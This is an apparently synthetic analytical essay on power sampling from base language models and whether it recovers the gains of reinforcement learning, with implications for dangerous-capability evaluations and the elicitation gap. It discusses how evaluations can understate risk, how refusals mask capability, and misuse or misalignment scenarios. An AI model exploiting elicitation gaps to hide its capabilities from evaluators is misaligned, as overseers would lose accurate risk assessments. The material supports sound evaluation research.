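# What power sampling from base models implies for capability elicitation and dangerous-capability assessment

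## The argument in outline and the terms it uses

A language model writes text one piece at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, and a separate rule, the sampling method, picks one. Changing this rule can change how well the same model does on a test. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested a rule they call power sampling, which favours outputs with a high probability as a whole. They reported that models using it scored nearly as well on several reasoning tests as the same models did after reinforcement learning, and better on some.

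Power sampling matters to the people who test AI models for dangerous abilities. Companies and governments want to know whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and they act on the test scores. If a different sampling method makes the same model perform much better, a modest score may reflect the tester's method more than the model's abilities.

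1. Sampling alone recovers most of what reinforcement learning gives a model.
2. What sampling recovers was already in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves.
3. The same holds for dangerous tasks.
4. Evaluators elicit less than this: their methods get less out of a model than power sampling would.

Conclusion: evaluations of base weights, meaning the weights as they stand before any reinforcement learning or other later training, understate risk.

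Karan and Du argue for the claims about sampling and about what the weights contain. They tested competition mathematics, short programming problems, graduate-level science questions and general helpfulness, so the step to dangerous tasks extends their work, as does the claim about evaluators. The conclusion depends on both extensions. If evaluators already used methods as strong as power sampling, their scores would include whatever such sampling can reach and would not understate the model's capabilities, however striking the results on mathematics.

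### From next-token probabilities to an answer

The pieces of text are tokens: words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, a language model assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole output is the product of these step-by-step probabilities:

p(whole output) = p(token 1) × p(token 2, given token 1) × p(token 3, given tokens 1 and 2) × …

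A sampler that draws each token according to its probability therefore also draws whole outputs according to theirs. Naive sampling means doing this once, with a plain prompt and no further adjustment.

A toy case adapted from Karan and Du's paper shows why it matters whether one looks at tokens or whole outputs. The vocabulary has two tokens, *a* and *b*, and each output is two tokens long. The model starts with *a* 40% of the time and *b* 60% of the time. After *a* it always writes *b*, and after *b* it writes either token with equal chance. The output *ab* therefore has a probability of 0.40, while *ba* and *bb* have 0.30 each, so the most likely output begins with *a* even though *b* is the more likely first token.

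Temperature is a setting that adjusts the next-token probabilities. At temperature τ, the sampler raises each one to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, while a lower temperature shifts probability from unlikely tokens to likely ones. At 0.5, for example, the sampler squares the probabilities before rescaling, so the toy model's 60% and 40% for the first token become 69% and 31%. Greedy decoding is the limit as the temperature approaches zero, where the sampler always picks the most likely token.

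In the toy case, greedy decoding starts with *b*, so it never produces *ab*, the most probable output. Even a milder temperature of 0.5 makes *ab* rarer, reducing its probability from 40% to 31%. Low-temperature sampling sharpens each next-token choice separately. Power sampling aims to sharpen the distribution over whole outputs, which would make *ab* more common.

### What training adds

Developers build a language model in stages. The first stage, pretraining, produces a base model. Developers run a huge amount of text through the model and adjust its weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

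A base model continues text and does not necessarily answer the questions it is given. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, gives the example of a quiz question, which a base model may well follow with another, such as "What is the capital of Italy?", because quiz questions usually appear in lists in its training text. A useless reply is therefore weak evidence that a base model lacks the knowledge, since the prompt may just have looked like the start of a different kind of document.

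Post-training is all the training that comes after pre-training. Developers train the model on examples of good answers, reward it for answers that people prefer, and teach it to refuse or avoid harmful requests (safety tuning). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that since January 2025, improvements in models have come increasingly from post-training and extra computation at the time of use, and less from model size alone.

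The argument concerns a form of post-training called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a task, a program checks the result, and training raises the probability of attempts that pass. In mathematics the program compares the final answer with a known solution; in coding it runs tests. GRPO, the algorithm Karan and Du compared with their sampler, draws several attempts at the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. An automatic check does not cover everything a developer might want to reward. As *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out, style, consistency and length may matter as well as correctness, and for open-ended tasks recent work has turned to written rubrics, which another language model uses to score the answers.

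RLVR can only reinforce attempts that the model has produced, so a question the model never gets right gives the training nothing to build on. This is one reason to suspect that RLVR mostly makes existing successes more frequent. But small improvements can add up, and each round of training may let the model find solutions that it would almost never have found a round earlier.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) says that post-training *elicits* a capability if it only makes already accessible behaviour more reliable, and *creates* one if it expands what the model can reach. Which of these post-training does is still disputed, and the claim that sampling recovers what was "already in the weights" is part of that dispute. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) suggests that there may be no single answer, because much depends on the model's state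 before post-training. A base model might have all the component skills for a kind of problem and still very rarely combine them into a complete solution.

### One attempt or many

Researchers report results on these tests as pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct, or as pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is. One model can score higher than another on pass@1 but lower on pass@k.

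Suppose a test has two questions, and a base model has a 20% chance of solving each one on any attempt. Its pass@1 is then 20%. Its pass@10, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts on a given question, is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If reinforcement learning makes the model solve one question every time and the other never, its average pass@1 rises to 50% and its average pass@10 falls to 50%.

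A similar crossing happens with real models. Karan and Du cite earlier studies in which base models, given enough attempts, overtook the same models after reinforcement learning. The reinforcement-learned models in those studies still did better on the first attempt, and power sampling is meant to match that advantage.

Pass@k counts a success if any of the *k* attempts is right, even if nobody could tell which one. A high pass@1 is therefore more useful than a high pass@k to someone who cannot check the answers.

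### What a dangerous-capability evaluation asks

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could materially help cause severe harm. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) set out an early version of the approach, in which the results would guide decisions about whether to train a model further, whether to deploy it and how heavily to secure it. Many developers now work this way. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, companies name in advance the abilities that would pose intolerable risk without safeguards, such as significantly helping people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use a biological weapon. They then test whether a new model has those abilities.

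The tests differ considerably in cost and realism. A developer may compare a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that it deemed safe enough to release. It may test for one skill whose absence would block an attack, such as talking a novice through laboratory procedures. Or it may have novices simulate a large part of the attack, some with the model and some without, and measure how much more often those with the model succeed.

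Evaluators cannot test the real harm, so they test substitutes. *Declare and Justify* (2024) describes the usual procedure. Evaluators work out how an AI system could cause harm, identify precursor abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones, design stand-in tasks for those precursors, and try to get the model to do the tasks. The procedure assumes that precursors appear early enough for somebody to notice and stop, and that evaluators are good at getting the model to do the tasks.

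The argument concerns a model's capabilities, or what it *can* do, rather than its propensities, or what it *tends* to do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) defines propensities as systematic tendencies in behaviour, such as biases, stylistic preferences and value alignment. A chatbot that declines to explain how to grow a pathogen has displayed a propensity. A dangerous-capability evaluation is meant to determine whether it could have given a correct explanation, which the refusal doesn't show.

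The reason to look past refusals is that someone who misuses a model may get around them. The evaluation group METR (2024), in an example protocol for testing whether models can carry out harmful tasks on their own, includes the case of someone who steals a model's weights and then prompts or fine-tunes it for harmful ends. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so misusing one doesn't require theft. Shevlane and colleagues therefore proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would suffice for extreme harm *assuming* misuse or misalignment, where misalignment means that the model applies its abilities in ways its developers did not intend.

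Propensity still affects how a deployed model behaves, but measuring capability cannot replace measuring propensity, or vice versa. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests what models would do if given dangerous tools, found that general capability was largely decoupled from safety propensity.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), a set of tools for evaluating models with downloadable weights, shows one way to separate the two. It estimates capability with WMDP, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that serve as a proxy for weapons-related knowledge. For each question, the toolkit compares the probabilities that the model's first token is A, B, C or D and takes the most probable letter as the model's answer, so it has an answer to mark even when the model's most likely reply is a refusal.

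Base models fit awkwardly into this practice. Without safety tuning, they have no trained refusals to get around, but they also haven't been trained to follow instructions. The Frontier Model Forum warns that evaluators may learn little from running a benchmark on an early-stage model before fine-tuning. The argument's conclusion applies most directly to tests done at that stage and to base models that developers release publicly.

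### Why a low score may not reassure

A high score is stronger evidence of what a model can do than a low score is of what it can't. A model that writes a working attack on a piece of software has shown that it has the ability. If it fails, it may lack the ability, but it may also have had a poor prompt, lacked a tool it needed, or had too few attempts. Its propensities can also lower its score. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* found that systems with similar capabilities performed differently on tasks, in predictable ways, because their propensities differed.

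Elicitation means trying to get a model to perform as well as it can, and so to remove these other explanations for failure. METR warns that evaluators can easily get a misleading result without deliberate elicitation. Under its protocol, they improve the prompts, the fine-tuning and the scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks), then judge their effort by whether another team could rapidly and predictably raise the score. If so, a low score is weak evidence of what the model would do if a team put more effort into elicitation.

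*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report on AI capabilities, argues that a claim about what a model can do is "really just a claim about a testing configuration" unless it states how the testers elicited the capability. The audit cites work by METR on certain agentic tasks, in which a model acts over many steps. Differences in elicitation affected results on those tasks much more than differences between model versions did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly warns that finding no risks through red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, does not show that the risks are low, particularly when the testers had limited access or resources.

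The elicitation gap is the difference between the score measured in an evaluation and the score that a specified, stronger elicitation effort would reach. Suppose a developer requires extra safeguards for any model that scores at least 50% on a test, and a base model scores 30% in an evaluation. The developer can't tell from the 30% alone whether the stronger effort would add ten points, leaving the model below the threshold, or twenty-five, putting it above.

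## How much of reinforcement learning's gain sampling recovers

The argument's first premise is that sampling alone recovers most of what reinforcement learning gives a model. Checking it takes three scores for the same model on the same test: a baseline, a score with power sampling and a score after reinforcement learning. The recovery share is then

share = (power sampling − baseline) ÷ (reinforcement learning − baseline)

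so 100% means that sampling does as well as the training did. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, Karan and Du's results give shares between 61% and 87%, depending on the baseline. A critical study of October 2026 got 18% to 27% on the same problems with other models, and no consistent gain on harder problems.

### The power distribution

The power distribution starts from the base model's probability for every possible whole output. It raises each one to a power α greater than 1 and rescales the results to add up to 1:

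power probability of output x = p(x)^α ÷ (sum of p(y)^α over all outputs y)

A power of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and a very large one puts nearly all the probability on the most likely output. Karan and Du mostly used a power of 4.

The two-token toy model shows how power sampling differs from low-temperature sampling. Raising the probabilities of *ab*, *ba* and *bb* (0.40, 0.30 and 0.30) to the fourth power gives 0.0256, 0.0081 and 0.0081. After rescaling, *ab* has a probability of 0.61, so the first token is *a* 61% of the time, up from 40% under the base model. Low-temperature sampling at the matching temperature of 1/4 instead raises the first token's own probabilities to the fourth power, giving 0.4⁴ for *a* and 0.6⁴ for *b*, so the first token is *a* only 17% of the time.

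The two methods do the same operations in a different order. For a first token of *b*, the power distribution adds 0.3⁴ and 0.3⁴, while low-temperature sampling adds 0.3 and 0.3 and then takes the fourth power, which gives a much larger number. Low-temperature sampling therefore favours tokens that lead to many moderately likely continuations, and the power distribution favours tokens that lead to a few very likely ones. *Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single correction factor for each token accounts for the whole difference. The factor is the sum of the probabilities of all possible continuations after that token, each raised to the same power. It is 1 after *a*, since *b* always follows, and 0.5⁴ + 0.5⁴, or 0.125, after *b*. Multiplying the low-temperature weights by these factors gives back the 61%.

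The definition of the power distribution does not depend on which answers are correct. Ji and colleagues give a constructed example in which a model asked for 2 + 2 either plans (40% of the time) or guesses (60%). Planning leads to the right answer 95% of the time and guessing 55%. Ordinary sampling is then right 71% of the time, sampling at temperature 1/4 about 74%, and the power distribution 86%. The power distribution does well here because the most likely complete output happens to be correct. If the right answer in the two-token model were *ba*, power sampling would cut its probability from 0.30 to 0.19.

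Reinforcement learning has no such restriction in principle. According to *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026), the power distribution is the ideal result of reinforcement learning when the reward is the model's own log-probability for its output, with a penalty for moving away from the base model. If the reward is for correctness instead, with the same kind of penalty, the ideal result multiplies every correct output's probability by the same factor before rescaling, however likely the output was. A factor of 7 would raise a correct *ba* from 0.30 to 0.75 after rescaling. Sampling can therefore replace this training only to the extent that the base model's most probable outputs are correct.

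Some evidence suggests that the answers a model gives after reinforcement learning were often already likely under the base model. Karan and Du found that a GRPO-trained model's answers to MATH500 were concentrated among outputs to which the base model assigned high likelihood. Answers from power sampling came from nearly the same region but were more spread out.

### How the sampler works

Exact sampling would require adding up the powered probabilities of too many possible outputs to be feasible. Karan and Du instead use the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard statistical method that needs only the ratio between two outputs' probabilities, so the sum cancels out. Their sampler writes a block of 192 tokens at low temperature. It then picks a random position in the text so far, rewrites everything from there on, and accepts the new version with probability min{1, [p(new) ÷ p(old)]^α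 × [q(old) ÷ q(new)]}, where q is the chance that the rewriting step would produce that version. Otherwise it keeps the old version. After ten attempts it adds another block and repeats, until the answer ends or reaches 3,072 tokens. The sampler returns a single answer but generates almost nine times as many tokens as usual.

This procedure would draw exactly from the power distribution if it had unlimited attempts, but with ten it may not come close, because random positions are often unhelpful. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Cutting at Decision Points*, point out that a proof may depend on an early choice of strategy, with most later tokens only working out the details. If the choice comes at token 20 of a 600-token answer, a random cut will reopen it about one time in thirty, and the other attempts will rewrite details.

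### What Karan and Du measured

The main results are for two seven-billion-weight base models from Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models. The GRPO versions were trained on MATH, the collection that MATH500 comes from. GPQA is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. All scores are percentages.

| Model and test | Naive | Low temperature | Power | GRPO | Share from naive | Share from low temperature |
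|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 | 87% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 | 86% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 | 92% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 | 53% | 29% |

The share of GRPO's gain that power sampling recovers depends heavily on the baseline. On MATH500, lowering the temperature raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 49.6% to 69.0%, which is two-thirds of GRPO's gain. Power sampling added 5.8 of the remaining 9.5 points. The 87% figure applies to an evaluator who would otherwise sample at temperature 1. For one who already uses a low temperature, which takes no extra compute, the figure is 61%.

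Scores from ordinary decoding, the naive baseline, are also less stable across studies than low-temperature scores. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) reports results for Qwen2.5-7B on the same problems. Its score with ordinary decoding was 39.0%, almost eleven points below Karan and Du's, but its low-temperature score was 63.1%, close to their 62.8%. A recovery share that starts from the low-temperature score is therefore easier to compare across studies.

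The GPQA shares are too noisy to support strong conclusions. Karan and Du's version has 198 questions. At a score of 35%, the standard error is √(0.35 × 0.65 ÷ 198), or 3.4 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends almost seven points either way. The Qwen2.5-7B scores correspond to 60 correct answers at low temperature, 63 with power sampling and 70 after GRPO. The model's 29% share therefore reflects three extra correct answers from power sampling, compared with ten from GRPO. Some of the noise cancels because all the methods were tested on the same questions, but a share based on so few answers could easily have come out near zero or near 100%. The MATH500 scores are more precise, with standard errors of about two points.

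The two Qwen models have identical naive scores on GPQA (27.8%) and on HumanEval (32.9%), a set of 164 short programming problems. This may be a coincidence. If it is a copying error, correcting it would change the naive shares on those tests.

On HumanEval, power sampling beat GRPO by 57.3% to 53.7% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and by 62.2% to 56.1% for Qwen2.5-7B. But the GRPO models had been trained only on mathematics, so the result suggests that power sampling carries over to programming better than mathematical training does. It is little evidence of how sampling would compare with reinforcement learning on programming itself.

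The third model, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, fits the argument poorly because it has already been through post-training and so is not a base model. The GRPO comparison was also weak, because training raised the model's MATH500 score only from 40.0% to 40.6% and lowered its HumanEval score from 21.3% to 13.4%. Power sampling reached 50.8% on MATH500 and 73.2% on HumanEval. The paper's most striking margin over reinforcement learning, 59.8 points, comes from this HumanEval comparison. Since GRPO gained almost nothing on one benchmark and lost ground on the other, it makes no sense to calculate the share of its gain that sampling recovers.

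### Why results on Qwen models may not generalise

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) give a specific reason for caution about Qwen in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO using rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. Random rewards raised its MATH500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 24.1 for rewarding a set of wrong answers and 29.1 for rewarding right answers. So random rewards, which carry no information about which answers are right, produced nearly three-quarters of the gain from rewarding right answers. Karan and Du took their GRPO implementation from this paper, and their GRPO version of the same model gained 28.9 points, almost the same as the paper's gain from rewarding right answers.

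Shao and colleagues traced part of the effect to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to write Python code as part of its reasoning, even though it cannot run the code. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time when they contained code and 28.0% when they did not. Training with spurious rewards raised the frequency of code from 65% to over 90%. In a February 2026 revision of the paper, the researchers explain that random rewards could do this because a step in GRPO that limits the size of each update also tends to amplify behaviour that was already common.

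Power sampling also amplifies what is already likely, so it is not very surprising that it does well on a model like this. Other models may be different. Spurious rewards mostly failed on Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, and the OLMo models improved significantly only when the rewards tracked correct answers. Where training depends on information about which answers are correct, a sampler without that information is less likely to match the result. Shao and colleagues advise researchers to check their methods on several model families, and the same advice applies to power sampling.

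Qwen2.5-Math-7B is also unusually sensitive to its prompt. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a blog post on the same project, reports that a prompt unrelated to the task improved its MATH500 score by 19.4% over Qwen's default prompt. Lowering the temperature happened to gain 19.4 points in Karan and Du's experiment.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu think the problem is wider. They examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported much lower scores for the untrained models than official or standardised evaluations did. In quite a few cases, the untrained model beat the trained one when properly tested. They list simple fixes, such as putting a few worked examples in the prompt, using the recommended temperature and extracting the final answer more reliably. If part of the gain credited to reinforcement learning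 is a correction for poor testing, then power sampling may be recovering some of the same correction, which a competent evaluator would already have made.

### Support from a faster sampler

The best evidence for power sampling since the original paper comes from Ji and colleagues. Their sampler estimates the correction factor directly instead of repeatedly rewriting text. At each step it takes the eight most likely candidates, writes eight trial continuations for each, and uses the probabilities of those continuations to decide which candidate to keep. The sampler ran up to about ten times as fast as Karan and Du's method and scored at least as well in every comparison.

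The most useful result is for DeepSeek-Math-7B, which is not a Qwen model. On MATH500 it scored 36.2% with naive sampling, 36.6% at low temperature and 46.4% with the new sampler. A version trained with GRPO scored 49.2%. The new sampler therefore recovered 78% of GRPO's gain over either baseline, because lowering the temperature hardly helped. Karan and Du's sampler reached 42.4% on this model, recovering 46% of the gain over low temperature. On the two Qwen models, the new sampler recovered 71% and 72% of the gain over low temperature.

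The effect also appeared in a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, whose score rose from 68.2% at low temperature to 74.8% with power sampling, although there was no reinforcement-learned version to compare it with. When Ji and colleagues applied their sampler to the GRPO-trained DeepSeek model, its score rose only from 49.2% to 50.2%. One would expect such a small gain if training had already done most of the sharpening.

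These results only partly replicate the original. For the two smaller Qwen models, the naive, low-temperature, GRPO and original power-sampling scores match Karan and Du's to the last digit, so Ji and colleagues apparently reused them. The new evidence about the original sampler comes from the DeepSeek and 32B results. Small tests were a problem here too. On GPQA, the DeepSeek model scored 43.0% at low temperature, better than with any power sampler, while the GRPO version scored no higher than the base model.

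Ji and colleagues also tested majority voting, which samples 16 answers to a question and picks the most common one. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 78.9% with voting, higher than with either power sampler and marginally higher than with GRPO. Qwen2.5-7B scored 67.0% with voting, lower than with either power sampler. So at least for questions with short final answers, the premise that sampling can match reinforcement learning doesn't depend on power sampling.

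Other researchers have kept the original sampler but changed how it chooses the point to rewrite from. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu rewrite from places where the model's uncertainty about the next token suddenly rises, which they take as a sign of a real decision. They report consistent improvements over other samplers and over models trained with reinforcement learning, including on problems from the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult contest for high-school students. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) develops a similar method after finding that highly uncertain positions are rare and tend to cluster.

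### A test against stronger reinforcement learning

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested the premise more stringently in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. They trained three base models, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems. They also ran Karan and Du's sampler on the original base models, with the same power and the same ten rewriting attempts per block. They limited responses to 8,192 tokens for every method. Ordinary sampling here means sampling at temperature 0.6, and its score is the baseline for calculating the share of reinforcement learning's gain that the sampler recovers.

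| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Greedy | Power | GRPO | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MATH500 | 71.1 | 71.8 | 73.5 | 84.4 | 18% |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH500 | 76.0 | 74.6 | 78.5 | 89.3 | 19% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH500 | 46.2 | 46.8 | 49.7 | 59.3 | 27% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 16.7 | 9.6 | 23.1 | below zero |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 9.6 | 13.3 | 13.8 | 22.9 | 31% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 26.7 | below zero |
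| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 20.8 | 23.3 | 20.4 | 26.3 | below zero |

On MATH500, power sampling improved all three models by 2.4 to 3.5 points, while GRPO added about 13. With Qwen3-4B, power sampling mostly made success more reliable on problems that ordinary sampling could already solve. Over eight runs, it solved 400 of the 500 problems at least once, while ordinary sampling solved 408.

Power sampling gave no consistent gain on AIME. It recovered a positive share of reinforcement learning's gain only for Qwen3-4B on the 2025 problems, and that share nearly disappears if greedy decoding is the baseline. Each AIME year has only 30 problems, so individual entries in the table are unreliable. But over the 90 problems from 2022 to 2024, power sampling and ordinary sampling with Qwen3-4B both scored 10.0%.

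The sampler also raised the proportion of AIME responses with no final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the proportion ending in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repetition is a plausible side effect of favouring likely text, since a model stuck in a loop can predict its next words almost perfectly. During Qwen3-4B's reinforcement learning, by contrast, the proportion of attempts without a valid final answer fell from about 41% to 3%.

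#### Borrowing tokens from the trained model

Zhang and colleagues then got far better results by running Qwen3-4B alongside its GRPO-trained version and comparing the two models' most likely next tokens. The base model wrote each token as usual unless these differed, in which case the procedure used the trained model's token. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, yet accuracy on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. This recovered 90.5% of the gain from GRPO training, with a 95% interval from 77% to 109%.

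The borrowed tokens come from the model trained with reinforcement learning, and the procedure runs that model at every step, so someone with only the base model could not use it as a better sampling method. Four per cent also understates the trained model's contribution. The answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so the trained model chose roughly 250 tokens in each one, and the base model had to continue from all of them.

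Zhang and colleagues ran controls to test how much those choices matter. All the answers with borrowed tokens began with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening. Forcing the base model to start with this word, with no other help, raised its score to 13.2%. This gain came from the base weights and was about a third of what training added, but the researchers knew which word to use from looking at the trained model. In another control, they kept the opening and used the base model's own most likely token wherever the two models disagreed. The score was 14.7%, compared with 18.4% when they used the trained model's tokens.

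The base model's uncertainty predicts well where the two models will differ most. But when Zhang and colleagues applied power sampling only at positions that a predictor had marked using this uncertainty, the score was 9.8%, no better than ordinary sampling. Fixed rules did worse. The trained model often writes "Wait" before checking its work, but making the base model write "Wait" at typical places cut its score to 4.5%. The difficulty was choosing the right token for the context, and here that choice came from training.

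### Whether the power distribution is what helps

Talwar and colleagues ask whether power sampling's score improvements, when they occur, come from sampling the power distribution. They conclude that existing samplers fail to reach that distribution at realistic budgets. In Karan and Du's sampler, the log-probabilities of the old and new versions of a text commonly differ by tens of units. A difference of ten means that one version is about 22,000 times as likely as the other, and raising the probabilities to the fourth power makes the ratio far larger. The sampler therefore accepts almost any more likely version and rejects almost any less likely one. In a test with 400 steps, it behaved much like a simple search for higher probability, and at high powers it soon got stuck.

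Power-SMC, a later sampler that extends many partial answers in parallel and periodically copies the promising ones, had a related problem. It started with 64 partial answers, but after only 64 more tokens they were statistically equivalent to about eight. By the end, all the remaining answers came from six distinct beginnings.

If these methods are searching for likely text, a cruder search should work nearly as well. Talwar and colleagues tried best-of-N selection, which generates several complete answers (16 in their tests) at low temperature and keeps the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. They also tried a version that, every 64 tokens, keeps the four most likely partial answers and copies them. For the Qwen2.5-7B base model on MATH500, low-temperature sampling scored 63.1% and Power-SMC 70.6%. Best-of-N selection by average log-probability per token reached 67.2%,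 just over half of Power-SMC's gain over low-temperature sampling, and the copying version reached 70.0%, nearly all of it. For Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, which is already post-trained, the two methods recovered 43% and 80% of the gain.

The details of the selection rule seem to matter. When Talwar and colleagues picked the answer with the highest total log-probability, without averaging over its length, the base model scored 62.6%, slightly worse than low-temperature sampling. This rule favours short answers, because each extra token can only lower the total. Ji and colleagues had found best-of-N selection clearly weaker than power sampling on mathematics, but they also chose the answer with the highest log-likelihood, apparently without adjusting for length. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu still found their sampler ahead of best-of-N in most settings when both were allowed about the same number of tokens,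 so simple selection may not capture all of the gain.

Talwar and colleagues also tried fine-tuning models to match the power distribution. This beat every other method on the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, scoring 78.4% on MATH500 and 41.0% on GPQA. For Phi, it did worse than Power-SMC on MATH500. With the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the only base model in the study, training collapsed and the model gave uselessly short answers. The approximate samplers had avoided this because they never got close enough to the power distribution, so sampling from it more faithfully can make a base model's answers worse.

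This undermines the theory behind power sampling more than it does the first premise. An evaluator wants to know what score a set of weights can reach, and for that it matters little whether the sampler follows the exact distribution its designers intended. The study's accuracy comparison also leaves out Karan and Du's original sampler and any model trained on correct answers, so it can't be used on its own to calculate how much of reinforcement learning's gain sampling recovers. It does show that a selection procedure that needs little compute may get much of the same benefit.

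The gains from different methods also don't simply add together. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (Yang, Sun and Ma, 2026) combined power sampling with majority voting and found that accuracy fell in seven of nine settings, by as much as 18.5 points. Voting works when several lines of reasoning lead to the same right answer. Power sampling can shift probability away from these and towards a single high-probability wrong answer, even while raising the total probability of being right.

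### Why the studies disagree

Different baselines explain part of the gap between Karan and Du's 87% and Zhang and colleagues' 18% to 27%. Zhang and colleagues' baseline was sampling at temperature 0.6 with the least likely tokens excluded, which is much closer to Karan and Du's low-temperature baseline than to their naive one. The fair comparison is therefore between 18% to 27% and Karan and Du's 61% and 70%.

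The two papers still differ widely in the share of reinforcement learning's gain that sampling recovers, mostly because their gains from sampling differ. Power sampling added 5.8 and 7.8 points over low-temperature sampling in Karan and Du's MATH500 experiments, but only 2.4 to 3.5 points over ordinary sampling in Zhang and colleagues'. Reinforcement learning added 9.5 and 11.2 points in Karan and Du's experiments and about 13 in Zhang and colleagues'. Even if it had added only ten points in the latter, sampling would have recovered between 24% and 35% of the gain.

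The sampler's settings may be one reason the results differ. Both teams divided the maximum length into 16 blocks and made ten rewriting attempts per block. But Zhang and colleagues allowed 8,192 tokens instead of 3,072, which would make each block 512 tokens long instead of 192. Karan and Du note that larger blocks need more attempts, so the newer test may have made too few. Smaller blocks or better-chosen cuts might have improved its results. The models also differ, and the 5- to 8-point gains over low temperature come mostly from the Qwen2.5 family, with DeepSeek-Math as the exception.

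The effect of sharpening also depends on how difficult the problems are. At low temperature, the Qwen models answer MATH500 problems correctly more often than not, so favouring their most likely answers tends to favour correct ones. But Qwen3-4B gets only about a tenth of AIME problems right. On the rest, its most likely answer is usually wrong, and sharpening can make that answer more common.

How much of the gain power sampling can recover also depends on how much reinforcement learning lengthens the model's answers. In Karan and Du's experiment, the GRPO model's answers averaged 671 tokens, barely more than the base model's 600, and power sampling matched it at 679. In Zhang and colleagues' training run for Qwen3-4B, the median attempt grew from 521 tokens to 3,917, and on AIME the trained model's answers were twice as long as the base model's. Power sampling is badly suited to reproducing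 such increases. If a model gives each token a probability of 0.95 on average, an answer with 3,000 extra tokens is about 10⁶⁷ times less likely as a whole, even before power sampling raises its probability to the fourth power. Karan and Du call long-form reasoning a defining characteristic of reinforcement learning, so the training they compared against seems to be the less typical case.

The evidence therefore supports the first premise well for short mathematics problems and modest reinforcement learning, mainly in Qwen2.5 models, with some confirmation from DeepSeek-Math. The evidence is mostly against the premise for training that teaches a model to reason at length about problems it usually gets wrong. The main exception is Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu's report of beating reinforcement-learned models on tests that include AIME 2026. A direct way to settle this would be to run their sampler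 on Zhang and colleagues' base models, with the same prompts and problems, and compare the results with those of the versions trained to write long answers.

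## What it means for a capability to be latent in a model's weights

The argument's second premise is that what sampling recovers was already in the model's weights. This is trivially true in one sense, because a language model usually gives every token in its vocabulary some probability at every step, and so gives some probability to every possible text, including a correct proof of any provable theorem. A nonzero probability of outputting an answer is therefore no evidence that the model has any ability to find it.

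Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, describe an imaginary model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks each token at random with equal probability. UNIFORM could produce any answer that a real model gives, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, its chance of producing a particular 100-token answer is about 1 in 10⁴⁷⁰. Saying that a capability is "in the weights" is meaningful only if it describes something that UNIFORM lacks.

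### A definition that includes the budget

According to the philosophers Harding and Sharadin, machine-learning researchers mostly work with a simple idea of capability: a model can do a task if it does so reliably under some set of background conditions. They identify the model with its architecture and parameters, and they count the prompt and the sampling procedure among the background conditions. The premise depends on this reading, because switching to power sampling then changes the conditions but not the model, so a higher score reveals something about the base model.

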